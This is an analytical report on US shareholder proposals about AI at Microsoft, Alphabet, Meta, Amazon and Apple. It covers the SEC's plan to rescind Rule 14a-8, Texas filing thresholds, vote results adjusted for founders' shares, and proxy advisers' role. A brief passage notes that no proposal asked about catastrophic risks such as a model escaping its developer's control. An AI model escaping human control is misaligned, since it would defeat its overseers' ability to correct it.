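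McRitchie reports that the SEC expects rescinding the rule to save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but that the agency puts no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. The cost per proposal may be a nuisance for a small company, but Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026 averages about the same amount every 11 seconds.

Opponents have tried to estimate the missing benefits. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, which found that a company's shares gained 1.3 percent more than expected when a governance proposal passed. That is a large return on $49,000, but it comes from successful proposals on matters such as takeover defences, so it has little bearing on AI proposals.

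A better argument for the SEC is that few people use the rule. Ising, Mueller and colleagues found in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that ten filers submitted a substantial majority of the more than 802 proposals in 2025. They advise companies and wrote before the SEC published its plan. Still, a habitual filer's proposal goes to every shareholder, and the others can vote it down.

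The SEC's claim that a federal rule has stunted state law is harder to accept in full. In the 1970 Dow Chemical case, the appeals court observed that the SEC had developed its own principles because state law provided so little guidance. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision, but the history suggests that state law was already limited before the SEC developed those principles.

Early letters in the SEC's comment file came from ICCR, Trillium and the Presbyterian Church (USA). As You Sow (2026) had objected before the text was public, arguing that rescission would end 83 years of federal enforcement of shareholders' right to raise concerns about corporate risk. Other commenters warned that companies could face more shareholder lawsuits (Corso, 2026). The investors' petition had suggested a compromise in which the SEC would keep the rule but leave disputes to the courts. The SEC maintains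 that no compromise would solve the problems it sees.

### Raising a proposal at the meeting itself

Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the annual meeting (a "floor proposal"). State law generally allows shareholders to bring "proper" business, and company bylaws usually set a deadline for giving notice of it.

Nearly all shareholders vote by proxy before the meeting, and a standard proxy card lets the company's representatives use their discretion on matters that it doesn't list. If a shareholder proposes from the floor that a developer publish its safety tests, those representatives can normally vote all the proxies they hold against it, provided that the company described the proposal in its proxy statement and disclosed how they would vote.

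SEC Rule 14a-4(c) currently lets the shareholder avoid this by notifying the company in time, filing a separate proxy statement and card, and sending them to holders of enough shares to pass the proposal, usually a majority. The company then loses its discretion to vote proxies on that proposal and must list the proposal on its own card to collect votes against it.

Ising and colleagues describe how two labour organisations, the AFL-CIO and the United Mine Workers of America, did this at the coal producer Warrior Met Coal in 2024. The organisations sent materials for five advisory proposals to holders of at least half the shares, and the company in effect had to include all five.

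The universal proxy card has made such campaigns more practical. Even a filer with no board candidates of its own can list the company's candidates beside its proposal, without asking for their consent. Shareholders can then vote on everything using the filer's card, while the company's card lacks the proposal. Lawyers call a campaign in which the filer has no candidates a "zero slate" campaign.

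### The proposed check box

The SEC's amendment to Rule 14a-4(c) would restore companies' discretion to vote proxies on a proposal even after its filer had written to a majority. The company would briefly describe the proposal in its proxy statement, say how it meant to vote, and add a check box to its proxy card. It could then vote a shareholder's proxy against the proposal unless that shareholder ticked the box.

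Suppose a company has 1,000 shares with one vote each. Holders of 200 shares return the filer's card and vote for the proposal. Holders of 700 return the company's card, which omits the proposal, and holders of the other 100 don't vote.

- Under the current rule, the company can't use its 700 proxies on the proposal, so the count is 200 to nil.
- Under the amendment, if holders of 70 of the 700 shares tick the box, the company casts the remaining 630 votes against. Support is 200 ÷ 830, or 24 percent.

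Ticking the box removes a vote against the proposal but doesn't add one in favour, because shareholders can vote in favour only on the filer's card. The proposal would therefore pass only if holders of more than 500 of the 700 shares ticked the box.

McRitchie objects that silence would count as consent. The SEC answers that shareholders would gain control, because they currently can't withhold this discretion without withholding the whole proxy. That is true, but the default matters a lot when most people leave boxes blank. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists reversing the default among the alternatives in its table of contents, so the SEC did at least consider it.

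A company might still voluntarily print a popular proposal in its proxy materials. Mondaq points out that the amendment still allows zero-slate campaigns, in which a shareholder solicits votes for a proposal without nominating directors, and a company may not want its shareholders to switch to the filer's more complete card.

Shareholders can also campaign for votes without collecting proxies. This is called an exempt solicitation because it requires no separate proxy statement. A holder of more than $5 million of a company's shares must file a notice with the SEC when it makes such an appeal in writing. Smaller holders used to file notices voluntarily to place their arguments in the SEC's public database alongside the company's documents, but SEC staff ended that practice in early 2026. Smaller holders can still publish their arguments on a website, but other investors have to find them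 there.

### Bylaws that promise a place on the ballot

A company could also commit in its bylaws to print qualifying proposals. Ising and colleagues think such bylaws would work best with conditions that are easy to check, such as a substantial minimum holding and a limit on the number of proposals, because nobody would then have to judge what counts as ordinary business.

Proxy access, which lets certain long-term shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's proxy card, is a precedent. After a court struck down an SEC rule on proxy access in 2011, companies adopted it one by one through their bylaws. McRitchie reports that it spread from six companies to about 800. But he credits shareholder proposals for this, which suggests that companies adopted the bylaws partly because shareholders could use Rule 14a-8 to demand them. Without Rule 14a-8, shareholders would have less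 power to obtain bylaws that replace it. Boards can also often change bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a board that granted this right could later narrow it.

### Delaware and advisory proposals

Most listed American companies, including Alphabet and Amazon, are Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's statute, shareholders may transact "any other proper business" at the annual meeting. The state's courts have not settled whether an advisory proposal qualifies.

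SEC Chairman Atkins has argued that shareholders have no inherent right to a non-binding vote, so a company need not hold one unless the law or its own governing documents provide for it. *Rule 14a-8 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that no company tried to refuse a vote on this ground in the 2026 season.

Delaware companies have put advisory proposals to a vote for decades, but they did so under a federal rule, which weakens the practice as evidence that state law permits them. Still, a meeting where shareholders may discuss the business seems a natural place for them to express an opinion about it, and "proper business" is broad enough to cover that.

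If the courts sided with Atkins, filers would have to write binding bylaws instead. The main guide is *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2008. A union pension fund had proposed a bylaw requiring the software company CA to repay shareholders' costs in certain board contests. The court held that this was a proper subject for a shareholder vote, but that the bylaw as written would break state law because it could force directors to pay even when they judged that a contest had harmed the company.

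By that reasoning, a bylaw creating a board committee on AI safety would probably have a better chance than one banning the release of any model that failed a particular test, because the ban would override the directors' judgment. Some investors who would support a request for information might also hesitate to vote for a binding bylaw.

### Texas and the million-dollar stake

Texas has already set a higher bar, which matters here because SpaceX is a Texas corporation. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but a company has to opt in, as Speck, Meskill and Leitch (2025), in *New Texas Law Applicable to “Nationally Listed Corporations” Sets Forth Heightened Requirements*, explain. In the version of the bill in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057*, a shareholder or group of shareholders must meet three conditions:

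- hold voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3 percent of the voting shares
- hold them for at least six months before the meeting and until it ends
- solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power entitled to vote on the proposal

The law firm Haynes Boone confirms that the smaller of the two holdings is enough. Three percent is less than $1 million only at a company whose voting shares are worth less than about $33 million, so the minimum at any large developer would be $1 million. The six-month holding period is shorter than any under Rule 14a-8, and shareholders may pool their shares to meet the minimum, which the federal rule forbids.

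Shareholders must approve the new conditions only if the company puts them in its certificate of formation, its founding document (Holmes and Spedale, 2025, *What Corporate Lawyers Need to Know About Recent Changes to Texas Law*). The conditions don't apply to board nominations, so a fund could nominate a replacement director without meeting the requirements that a religious order would face if it proposed a report on AI safety.

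As long as Rule 14a-8 remains in force, it is unclear whether a Texas company could use these conditions to reject a proposal that meets the federal requirements. Ising and colleagues say more generally that nobody knows how far the federal rule overrides state law. Rescinding the rule would settle the question in the company's favour.

### The price of one AI proposal

In a hypothetical example, a shareholder wants a developer to publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities every year. Each share has one vote. The 2,000 largest holders own just over half the shares, and the 20,000 largest own 67 percent.

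The prices here are assumptions. Drafting and presenting the proposal costs $5,000 by any route. A separate campaign adds $150,000 for lawyers and a firm that gathers votes, plus $5 for each holder it contacts.

| | Current Rule 14a-8 | Texas option | Separate solicitation outside Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum stake | $2,000, $15,000 or $25,000 | $1 million, alone or as a group | No federal minimum; bylaws may set conditions |
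| Holding period | Three, two or one years respectively | Six months before the meeting and through it | Depends on the bylaws |
| Holders the filer must contact | None | 20,000 | 2,000, to remove the company's discretion under current Rule 14a-4(c) |
| Filer's cost | $5,000 | $255,000 | $165,000 |

The filer keeps the $1 million investment required by the Texas minimum but does not recover the $255,000 spent on the campaign, whatever the result. Forty holders with $25,000 each could together meet the minimum and split the campaign cost at $6,375 each, if they could find one another and agree on a text. For a pension fund with $1 billion invested in the developer, $255,000 is less than 0.03 percent of its holding.

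Large pension funds and unions could therefore continue to file, as the two labour organisations did at Warrior Met Coal, but most religious orders and small campaign groups would need a richer investor to pay for them. If the SEC also adopts the check box, the company will vote most of the silent proxies against the proposal, even when the filer has spent the $255,000.

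## What AI proposals have asked for and how investors voted

Shareholders had voted on AI proposals for about three years before the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Most filers asked only for a report, which costs a company little and is harder for it to challenge as micromanagement. No AI proposal at Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Amazon has won a majority.

One of the first votes was at Alphabet in June 2023, where a proposal to disclose how the company's algorithms work received 17 percent of the vote, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*. Proposals about generative AI followed at Microsoft that December and at Apple, Alphabet and Meta in 2024. Glass Lewis notes that filers also targeted media companies such as Netflix and Paramount in 2024, probably because of the Hollywood strikes, but have since concentrated on technology companies. In 2026 the combined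 number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time.

### The requests and the filers behind them

The early proposals on generative AI were largely about misinformation. Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholders of technology and media companies, filed them at Meta and Alphabet in 2024 with the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Ekō (Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet*). The filers asked each company for an annual report "assessing the risks to the Company's operations and finances, and to public welfare" from false information that its AI created or helped to spread (Meta's proxy statement, quoted in Fortune, 2024). They also asked each company to explain what it would do about the problem and how it would measure success. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, put another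 misinformation proposal to Alphabet's shareholders in 2026.

In its proposal on training data, the conservative National Legal and Policy Center asked Meta to report on the risks of "the real or potential unethical or improper usage of external data" in its AI work (PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). The rest of the request, including the one-year deadline and the phrase about public welfare, matches Open MIC's text almost word for word, though the two groups agree on little else. Alphabet's shareholders voted on the training-data proposal in 2025 and 2026, and Microsoft's voted on one with the same wording in December 2025.

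Proposals on board oversight go further than requests for a report because they would change how directors organise their work. In 2025 Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for stronger board oversight of AI-related human rights risks, GeekWire reported. In 2026 the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, acting through the shareholder group SHARE, asked Alphabet to write AI oversight into the charter of its audit committee.

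At Microsoft, proposals about how customers use its AI and cloud services have won the most support. Two human rights proposals each got more than a quarter of the vote in December 2025. One was about data centres in countries with poor human rights records, such as Saudi Arabia, and the other about whether Microsoft's checks on its customers work. The votes followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology, according to GeekWire.

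Microsoft shareholders will vote again on the proposal on customer checks at the company's meeting on 8 December 2026. Its filers want Microsoft to evaluate whether customers such as armed forces use its technology to violate human rights or the laws of war. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) names a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, as lead filer. The order and its co-filers together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers. Shareholders will also vote on data operations in conflict regions, climate disclosure and separating the roles of chair and chief executive. The board opposes all four proposals (AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie*).

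The AFL-CIO ran its campaign at Apple and Disney in the interests of workers. In 2026 a shareholder asked Amazon to set up an advisory council where workers could comment on AI, and Walmart received a proposal about the effects of AI and automation on its staff.

The energy proposals began at Amazon in 2025 with a filing that ICCR lists as led by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. A year later, As You Sow, Trillium and two faith-based investors filed similar proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. They asked how each company would keep its climate commitments "given the massively growing energy demand from artificial intelligence and data centers", as quoted in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026). Inspire Investing, a conservative Christian investment firm, asked Alphabet to report on the water its AI development uses.

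### How much support they got

The table lists the main votes, with counts rounded to the nearest million. The counts come from Microsoft, Meta (2024), Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025). Alphabet's 2026 counts come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filing. Glass Lewis reported the percentages for Amazon and for Meta in 2025. Support is the number of votes for a proposal divided by the total votes for and against it.

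| Company and meeting | Subject | For / against (millions) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | Use of AI and ethical guidelines | Percentage only | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Data operations in human rights hotspots | 1,407 / 3,713 | 27.5% |
| | Human rights checks on customers | 1,337 / 3,738 | 26.3% |
| | Training data | 684 / 4,436 | 13.4% |
| | AI tools for oil and gas production | 448 / 4,671 | 8.8% |
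| | Censorship in generative AI | 36 / 5,104 | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, June 2023 | Targeted advertising and human rights | 2,281 / 10,381 | 18.0% |
| | Algorithm disclosures | 2,178 / 10,618 | 17.0% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI-driven advertising and human rights | 2,342 / 10,276 | 18.6% |
| | Misinformation | 2,223 / 10,396 | 17.6% |
| | AI principles and board oversight | 935 / 11,693 | 7.4% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | AI-driven advertising and human rights | 1,784 / 10,696 | 14.3% |
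| | Training data | 1,541 / 10,905 | 12.4% |
| | Climate goals | 1,025 / 11,459 | 8.2% |
| | Discrimination in generative AI | 57 / 12,419 | 0.5% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Training data | 1,511 / 10,807 | 12.3% |
| | Misinformation | 1,146 / 11,180 | 9.3% |
| | Climate goals and data centres | 907 / 11,427 | 7.4% |
| | AI in the audit committee's charter | 461 / 11,863 | 3.7% |
| | Water use | 185 / 12,131 | 1.5% |
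| Meta, May 2024 | Misinformation | 839 / 4,175 | 16.7% |
| Meta, May 2025 | Training data | Percentage only | 9.9% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Training data | 504 / 4,447 | 10.2% |
| | Climate commitments and data centres | 343 / 4,613 | 6.9% |
| | Data protection in AI chatbots | 328 / 4,629 | 6.6% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Climate commitments and data centres | Percentage only | 20.1% |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Climate commitments and data centres | Percentage only | 18.4% |
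| | Workers' advisory council on AI | Percentage only | 0.001% |

ICCR reports 23.2 percent support for Amazon's 2025 data-centre proposal rather than 20.1 percent, possibly because it left out insiders' shares. Microsoft's shareholders also rejected three proposals about AI risks in December 2024 (GeekWire).

The last result in the table is almost no evidence of what investors thought of the advisory council. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* lists four shareholder proposals on Amazon's printed ballot, and the council isn't among them. It was apparently a fifth proposal, which a shareholder raised at the meeting (Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary*). Amazon's representatives could normally vote the proxies they held against a proposal raised this way.

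In 2025, an Alphabet shareholder proposed from the floor that the company report on preloading AI apps onto Android phones. The proposal received 342 votes in favour and 12.5 billion against.

### Taking out the founders' votes

The results at Alphabet and Meta need adjusting for the founders' votes. If the founders hold a fraction *c* of the votes and cast them all against a proposal, its total support *s* comes entirely from everyone else:

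outside support = *s* ÷ (1 − *c*)

The formula gives the 26 percent mentioned earlier for the 2026 training-data proposal at both companies: 12.3 ÷ (1 − 0.529) at Alphabet and 10.2 ÷ (1 − 0.608) at Meta.

These estimates are too low. The values of *c* are the founders' share of all possible votes, but many outside shareholders don't vote, and brokers can't vote on these proposals for clients who haven't sent instructions. The founders' share of the votes cast is therefore larger. Mark Zuckerberg had about 3,419 million votes at Meta's 2026 meeting, and shareholders cast 4,951 million for or against the training-data proposal, so his share was 69 percent instead of 60.8. Without his votes, support rises to 32.9 percent, the figure corpgov reports in *Meta AGM Results*.

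Some analysts remove every share that carries extra votes, whoever owns it.

| Training data, 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | 12.3% | 10.2% |
| Adjusted by the founders' share of all votes | 26% | 26% |
| Adjusted by the founders' share of votes cast | 31% | 33% |
| All ten-vote shares removed | 38% | 33% |

At Meta the last two methods agree because Zuckerberg owns nearly all the ten-vote shares. At Alphabet, other people hold ten-vote shares carrying about 880 million votes. The 38 percent estimate assumes that all these holders voted against the proposal, but some may have supported it or not voted. The true figure for Alphabet is probably between 31 and 38 percent.

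The choice of method can turn a minority into a majority. Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* claims that 53.6 percent of independent shareholders supported the 2024 misinformation proposal. The simple formula, with Zuckerberg's 2026 share of the vote, would give about 43 percent. Open MIC's method is the better one for Meta, so a small majority of the outside votes cast probably did favour the report. (Open MIC's headline says "shareholders", but the calculation counts shares. A few large funds can outweigh thousands of small investors.)

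All these estimates assume that the founders voted against the proposals, as their boards recommended. Outsiders can't check this assumption because neither company publishes results by share class. A 2026 proposal asking Meta to publish them got 20.1 percent of the vote, or 64.7 percent by corpgov's count if Zuckerberg's votes are excluded.

The adjusted results allow comparison between companies. About a third of outside votes at Meta supported the training-data proposal, compared with 13.4 percent at Microsoft. Support for human rights checks was higher at Microsoft, at 26.3 percent, than at Meta, where corpgov's adjusted result for one proposal is 13.6 percent. The wording of the human rights proposals may have differed, but investors seem to have responded to each company's own controversies rather than to AI in general.

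### Why average support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The averages cover different proposals each year, so they don't show how support for the same proposals changed.

Four proposals went to a vote in both 2025 and 2026: training data at Alphabet and Meta, and climate goals at Alphabet and Amazon. Their average support fell from 12.7 to 12.1 percent. The average for all AI proposals fell by more than two percentage points over the same period, mostly because the set of proposals changed. Filers added unpopular requests, such as those about water and the audit committee. The workers' council proposal at Amazon alone lowered the 2026 average, which would be about 8.5 percent without it.

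The earlier drop is harder to explain. The table above shows four AI results for Alphabet and Meta in 2024, all below 21.4 percent, so higher votes elsewhere, most likely at Amazon, must have raised the average. Support for the advertising proposal at Alphabet, the best direct comparison between 2024 and 2025, fell by nearly a quarter, from 18.6 to 14.3 percent, while the overall average fell by more than half.

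Glass Lewis attributes the weak support for AI governance proposals to their prescriptive requests. It argues that investors won't override a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. This may explain why the audit committee proposal received 3.7 percent support, particularly as Glass Lewis thinks investors may also have worried about overloading that committee. Its other example, the council at Amazon, is poor evidence because of how the proxies worked. Prescriptiveness also doesn't explain why support for the misinformation proposal at Alphabet fell from 17.6 percent in 2024 to 9.3 percent in 2026, since the filers asked for a report both times.

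Better disclosure could explain some of that fall. Alphabet's board told shareholders in 2026 that its AI principles already limited the risk of misinformation. But it made a similar argument about training data, and support for the proposal on that subject barely changed.

A political explanation fits this contrast better. In the United States, the right often sees efforts against misinformation as censorship, while people on both sides worry about companies taking their data. Raimonde also reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals amid a political backlash. An index fund manager that holds several percent of a company can change a result by itself, so fewer votes from all three would lower support even if other investors' views stayed the same.

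The decline started before most of the AI proposals. In 2023 nearly every repeat proposal at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta lost a little support, according to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. Open MIC blamed political pressure and suspected the companies of lobbying other investors to abstain. Abstentions can't have made much difference at Alphabet. Its proposal on targeted advertising drew about 170 million abstentions that year, an unusually high number, but counting them all as votes in favour would have raised support only from 18 to 19 percent.

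Support also depends on who files a proposal, but a filer's politics don't fully predict the vote. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* finds that support for social proposals from opponents of environmental and social investing averaged 2 percent at technology companies. The National Legal and Policy Center, one of these opponents, won several times that support on training data because it raised a concern that other investors shared. At Alphabet, its proposal received more support than any other environmental or social proposal on the 2026 ballot, including those from progressive filers.

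Cooley reports that environmental and social proposals at technology companies each averaged 13 percent support in 2026. Microsoft's training data proposal received almost exactly that much, and Amazon's data centre proposal received more. AI proposals are therefore not especially unpopular where each share has one vote. Their average at the three companies is low in large part because eight of the ten counted in 2026 were at Alphabet or Meta, where some shares carry more votes than others.

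### Did any company change what it did?

The most direct claim of success concerns Microsoft. Its shareholders rejected a proposal on misinformation in December 2023, and the following May the company published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report. Open MIC says the report partly met the filers' request, for example by including some measurements of AI risk. But in July 2023, Microsoft had already promised an annual report on responsible AI as part of its voluntary commitments to the White House. The proposal may have influenced what went into the report, but it probably wasn't the reason Microsoft published one.

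Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the 2026 proposal on audit committee oversight. The committee is more likely the result of a shareholder lawsuit than of a proposal. Earlier in 2025, Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee to settle a case in which shareholders accused its directors of exposing the company to antitrust liability. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead treats the committee as the one case where a proposal led the company to act.

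Microsoft's handling of its Israeli military contracts is a third possible case. Its first review did not identify misuse. A second, which followed press reports, found that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. The company published a summary in June 2026, six months after 26.3 percent of votes backed the human rights proposal. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says Microsoft had promised to share the findings, and complains that the summary omits the review's methods and gives no deadlines for improvement. Journalists and protesting employees influenced the review more than the vote did, though the vote may have made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter.

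Filers of data centre proposals have achieved little so far. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet all told shareholders that they already disclose enough about their climate work. In its proxy statement, Amazon cited its existing reports on carbon intensity and its efforts to shrink the carbon footprint of AI (Boardroom Alpha). The filers ultimately want the companies to power their data centres without new fossil fuel plants, and a report would only be a first step towards that.

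Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the exact percentage matters less than letting investors signal concern and teaching others about the risks. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested that pointing out a risk could affect share prices. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure, and a campaign that claims them can never clearly fail. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that had pressed banks and large polluters over climate promises, judged its own work more strictly. When it announced in May 2026 that it was closing, it wrote that holding companies to account through their investors "only works at the margins."

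Proposals can achieve more when managers need outside votes. Raimonde's examples of success are FedEx, which reviewed its severance policies for executives, and Netflix, which agreed to hold annual elections for all its directors. Neither company had a founder with a majority of the votes, and both changes were about governance, the subject on which investors most often support shareholder proposals. Cooley found that governance proposals averaged 34 percent support in 2026, about twice the average for environmental or social ones.

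### The missing subject

No proposal that reached a vote at these five companies between 2023 and 2026 appears to have asked directly about catastrophic risk, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, or which safety tests it must pass before release. The proposals on board oversight at Alphabet came closest, since a committee responsible for AI could examine such questions. They received 7.4 and 3.7 percent of the vote.

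One reason may be that the churches, unions, climate groups and privacy campaigners who file proposals brought concerns to AI that they already had about other industries. No comparable group of shareholders specialises in AI safety. Filers also find it easier to persuade investors with harm that has already happened. The human rights proposals at Microsoft could cite surveillance data on its servers, while a proposal about catastrophic risk has to rely on tests and forecasts.

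A safety proposal could reuse the wording that Open MIC and the National Legal and Policy Center both used, replacing misinformation or training data with dangerous capabilities. It could ask for an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare, without telling managers which tests to run. The votes on training data suggest that such a proposal might win 10 to 20 percent at Microsoft or Amazon, and perhaps a third of the outside votes at Alphabet or Meta. This is a guess, because investors who worry about their data may worry less about a disaster that hasn't happened.

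## Proxy advisers and the political campaign against them

Many of the outside votes on AI proposals come from funds that buy advice from ISS or Glass Lewis. Since 2025, federal agencies and state governments have tried to weaken both firms, and a few large investors have stopped relying on them.

### How a policy becomes a vote

ISS revises its benchmark policy, the rules behind its standard recommendations, every year after surveying investors and companies and inviting comments on a draft. Mondaq's *ISS STOXX Governance Announces Results Of Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey* reports that 141 investors and investor groups answered the survey for 2027, along with 112 companies and other respondents. It found that 64 percent of the investors thought ISS should consider a director's long service when judging independence, while 74 percent of the non-investors thought length of service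 shouldn't matter. ISS planned to announce the final policy by early December 2026 and apply it to meetings from 1 February 2027.

Once a company publishes its proxy statement, ISS analysts apply its benchmark policy to each item and recommend a vote. Clients can instead choose a specialised policy, such as the one for sustainability-minded investors, or write their own for ISS to apply.

ISS and Glass Lewis also run software that many funds use to vote. It fills in a client's votes under the policy the client has chosen, and those votes stand unless the client changes them before the deadline. A fund that never changes any has in effect delegated its vote, whereas a fund with a detailed custom policy may be using the adviser mainly to carry out its own instructions. Most Glass Lewis clients use custom or specialised policies, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment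 On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026).

### What the advisers recommend on AI

For 2026, ISS added a section on AI to its sustainability policy. ISS says the section puts its existing practice in writing. *Sustainability US Policy Updates* generally recommends voting for proposals that ask for reports or policies "in line with internationally accepted frameworks". The listed risks include child safety, misinformation, water use, surveillance and effects on workers. ISS doesn't list a model escaping its developer's control, but the policy also covers "safety and security issues", so a request to publish dangerous-capability tests would probably qualify.

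Under its 2026 benchmark policy, ISS judges proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political contributions case by case, whereas it had generally supported them before. According to Mayer Brown's *ISS Announces 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2025), ISS cited falling investor support (except on political contributions), varying regulation and better disclosure by companies. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) suggests that political pressure may also have played a part. Microsoft's first annual meeting under the new policy is on 8 December 2026 and includes a proposal on human rights checks on customers.

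The change in ISS's written policy probably mattered less than it seems. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) shows that ISS backed 68 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2021, 43 percent in 2024, 10 percent in 2025 and 13 percent in 2026. The steepest fall came a year before the new policy, and Westcott concludes that ISS was changing its rules to match its practice.

Glass Lewis added AI oversight to its benchmark guidelines for 2025. It generally doesn't hold a company's AI oversight against directors, but it may recommend votes against those responsible if poor oversight or management of AI has caused shareholders material harm.

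The table shows ISS's recommendations on five AI proposals from 2026, as Westcott reports them, alongside the results. The last column removes the founders' share of all votes, so it is a low estimate.

| Proposal | ISS recommendation | Official support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, Alphabet | For | 12.3% | 26% |
| Training data, Meta | For | 10.2% | 26% |
| Misinformation, Alphabet | Against | 9.3% | 20% |
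| Surveillance and censorship, Alphabet | Against | 6% | 13% |
| AI in the audit committee's charter, Alphabet | Against | 3.7% | 8% |

Glass Lewis reviewed the season's AI votes at these companies without listing its own recommendations. ISS supported two proposals, both from the conservative National Legal and Policy Center, and opposed the three from left-leaning filers. This pattern does not fit the view that ISS simply promotes progressive causes.

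### How many votes a recommendation moves

Cooley found that social proposals at Russell 3000 companies in 2026 averaged 34 percent support when ISS backed them and 10 percent when it didn't. Cooley warns that the figures show correlation only, so the 24-point gap doesn't establish how much support ISS's backing adds. ISS and investors read the same proxy statements and may independently like the same proposals. ISS also consults investors before it writes its policy, and investors can choose an adviser they already agree with.

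Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found a way around this problem in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). ISS used to look harder at executive pay if a company's shareholder returns over one and three years were both below the median for its industry. A company just under that line is much like one just over it, but ISS was more likely to oppose its pay plan. Any sudden drop in support at the line must therefore come from ISS:

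effect of a negative recommendation = drop in support at the line ÷ rise in the rate of negative recommendations at the line

Malenko and Shen found that ISS opposition reduced support in say-on-pay votes by 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, if ISS opposes an extra 16 companies in every 100 and average support across all 100 drops by 4 points, the effect of ISS opposition is 4 ÷ 0.16, or 25 points.

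That is a large effect, though it may have shrunk. In Cooley's 2026 figures, say-on-pay support averaged 94.4 percent with ISS's backing and 73.5 percent without it, a gap of about 21 points. If such gaps overstate ISS's influence, its true effect across these companies is now less than 21 points. Westcott also thinks ISS's influence over pay votes is declining, because investors increasingly do their own analysis.

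In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) disagree, concluding that ISS's influence has not waned. They work for Teneo, which advises companies. Among the larger S&P 500 companies they studied, the say-on-pay gap widened from 26 points to 28 in 2026, and the gap on social proposals widened from 18 to 24, while ISS backed slightly fewer of those proposals.

But a gap can widen just because ISS becomes choosier. Suppose five proposals would get 5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent whatever ISS did. If ISS backs the top two, they average 30 percent and the others about 7, a gap of 23 points. If it backs only the top one, the gap is 40 minus 10, or 30 points, though ISS hasn't changed any votes. Carter and colleagues' governance results fit this explanation, since the gap fell from 35 points to 23 as ISS raised its support for those proposals from 55 to 66 percent.

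The old 25-point estimate of ISS's influence is probably too high for AI proposals. It implies that almost no outside shareholders would have backed the training-data proposals without ISS's support, yet a fifth of Alphabet's outside votes went to the misinformation proposal against ISS's advice. Outside support for the training-data proposal at Alphabet was 6 to 18 points higher than for the other three, and some of that difference must reflect the proposals' subjects. Even a 25-point increase in outside support would add only about 12 points to the official result at Alphabet and 10 at Meta.

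### The campaign of 2025 and 2026

Texas passed the first of the new state laws. Mondaq's *Federal Court Blocks Enforcement Of Texas Proxy Advisor Disclosure Law* explains that advisers would have had to notify clients and the company whenever advice on a Texas company was not based solely on financial interests, and to produce a detailed economic analysis whenever they opposed management. On 29 August 2025, three days before the law took effect, a federal judge stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis while their lawsuits continue.

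The two firms argue that a recommendation is protected speech, that such laws burden only advice that managers dislike, and that one state may not regulate advice given nationwide. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) reports that the firms have since won injunctions in three other states with similar arguments. The injunctions are preliminary, and legislators could rewrite the laws to treat advice for and against managers alike.

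The Texas injunction protects only the firms that sued. According to Westcott, As You Sow, which also runs a voting service, told subscribers in 2025 that it would temporarily vote with management on every item at companies based or incorporated in Texas. If that policy is still in force, it covers SpaceX, where the service would have to vote against the kind of proposal that As You Sow itself files.

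On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, "Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors" (Carlton Fields, *What Part Will the SEC Play in Proxy Adviser Drama*). He told the SEC to consider whether proxy advisers must register as investment advisers and whether their clients might count as a "group", and he also assigned tasks to the antitrust and labour authorities (Mondaq, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused On Proxy Advisors*).

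The "group" idea could do the most damage to the advisers' business. At most large companies, the funds that use ISS almost certainly hold, together, far more than the 5 percent at which a group has to disclose its stake. If following the same recommendation made them a group, many would stop following it. But the order only asks the SEC to evaluate the idea, and it isn't clear that two funds have agreed to act together when they independently take the same advice.

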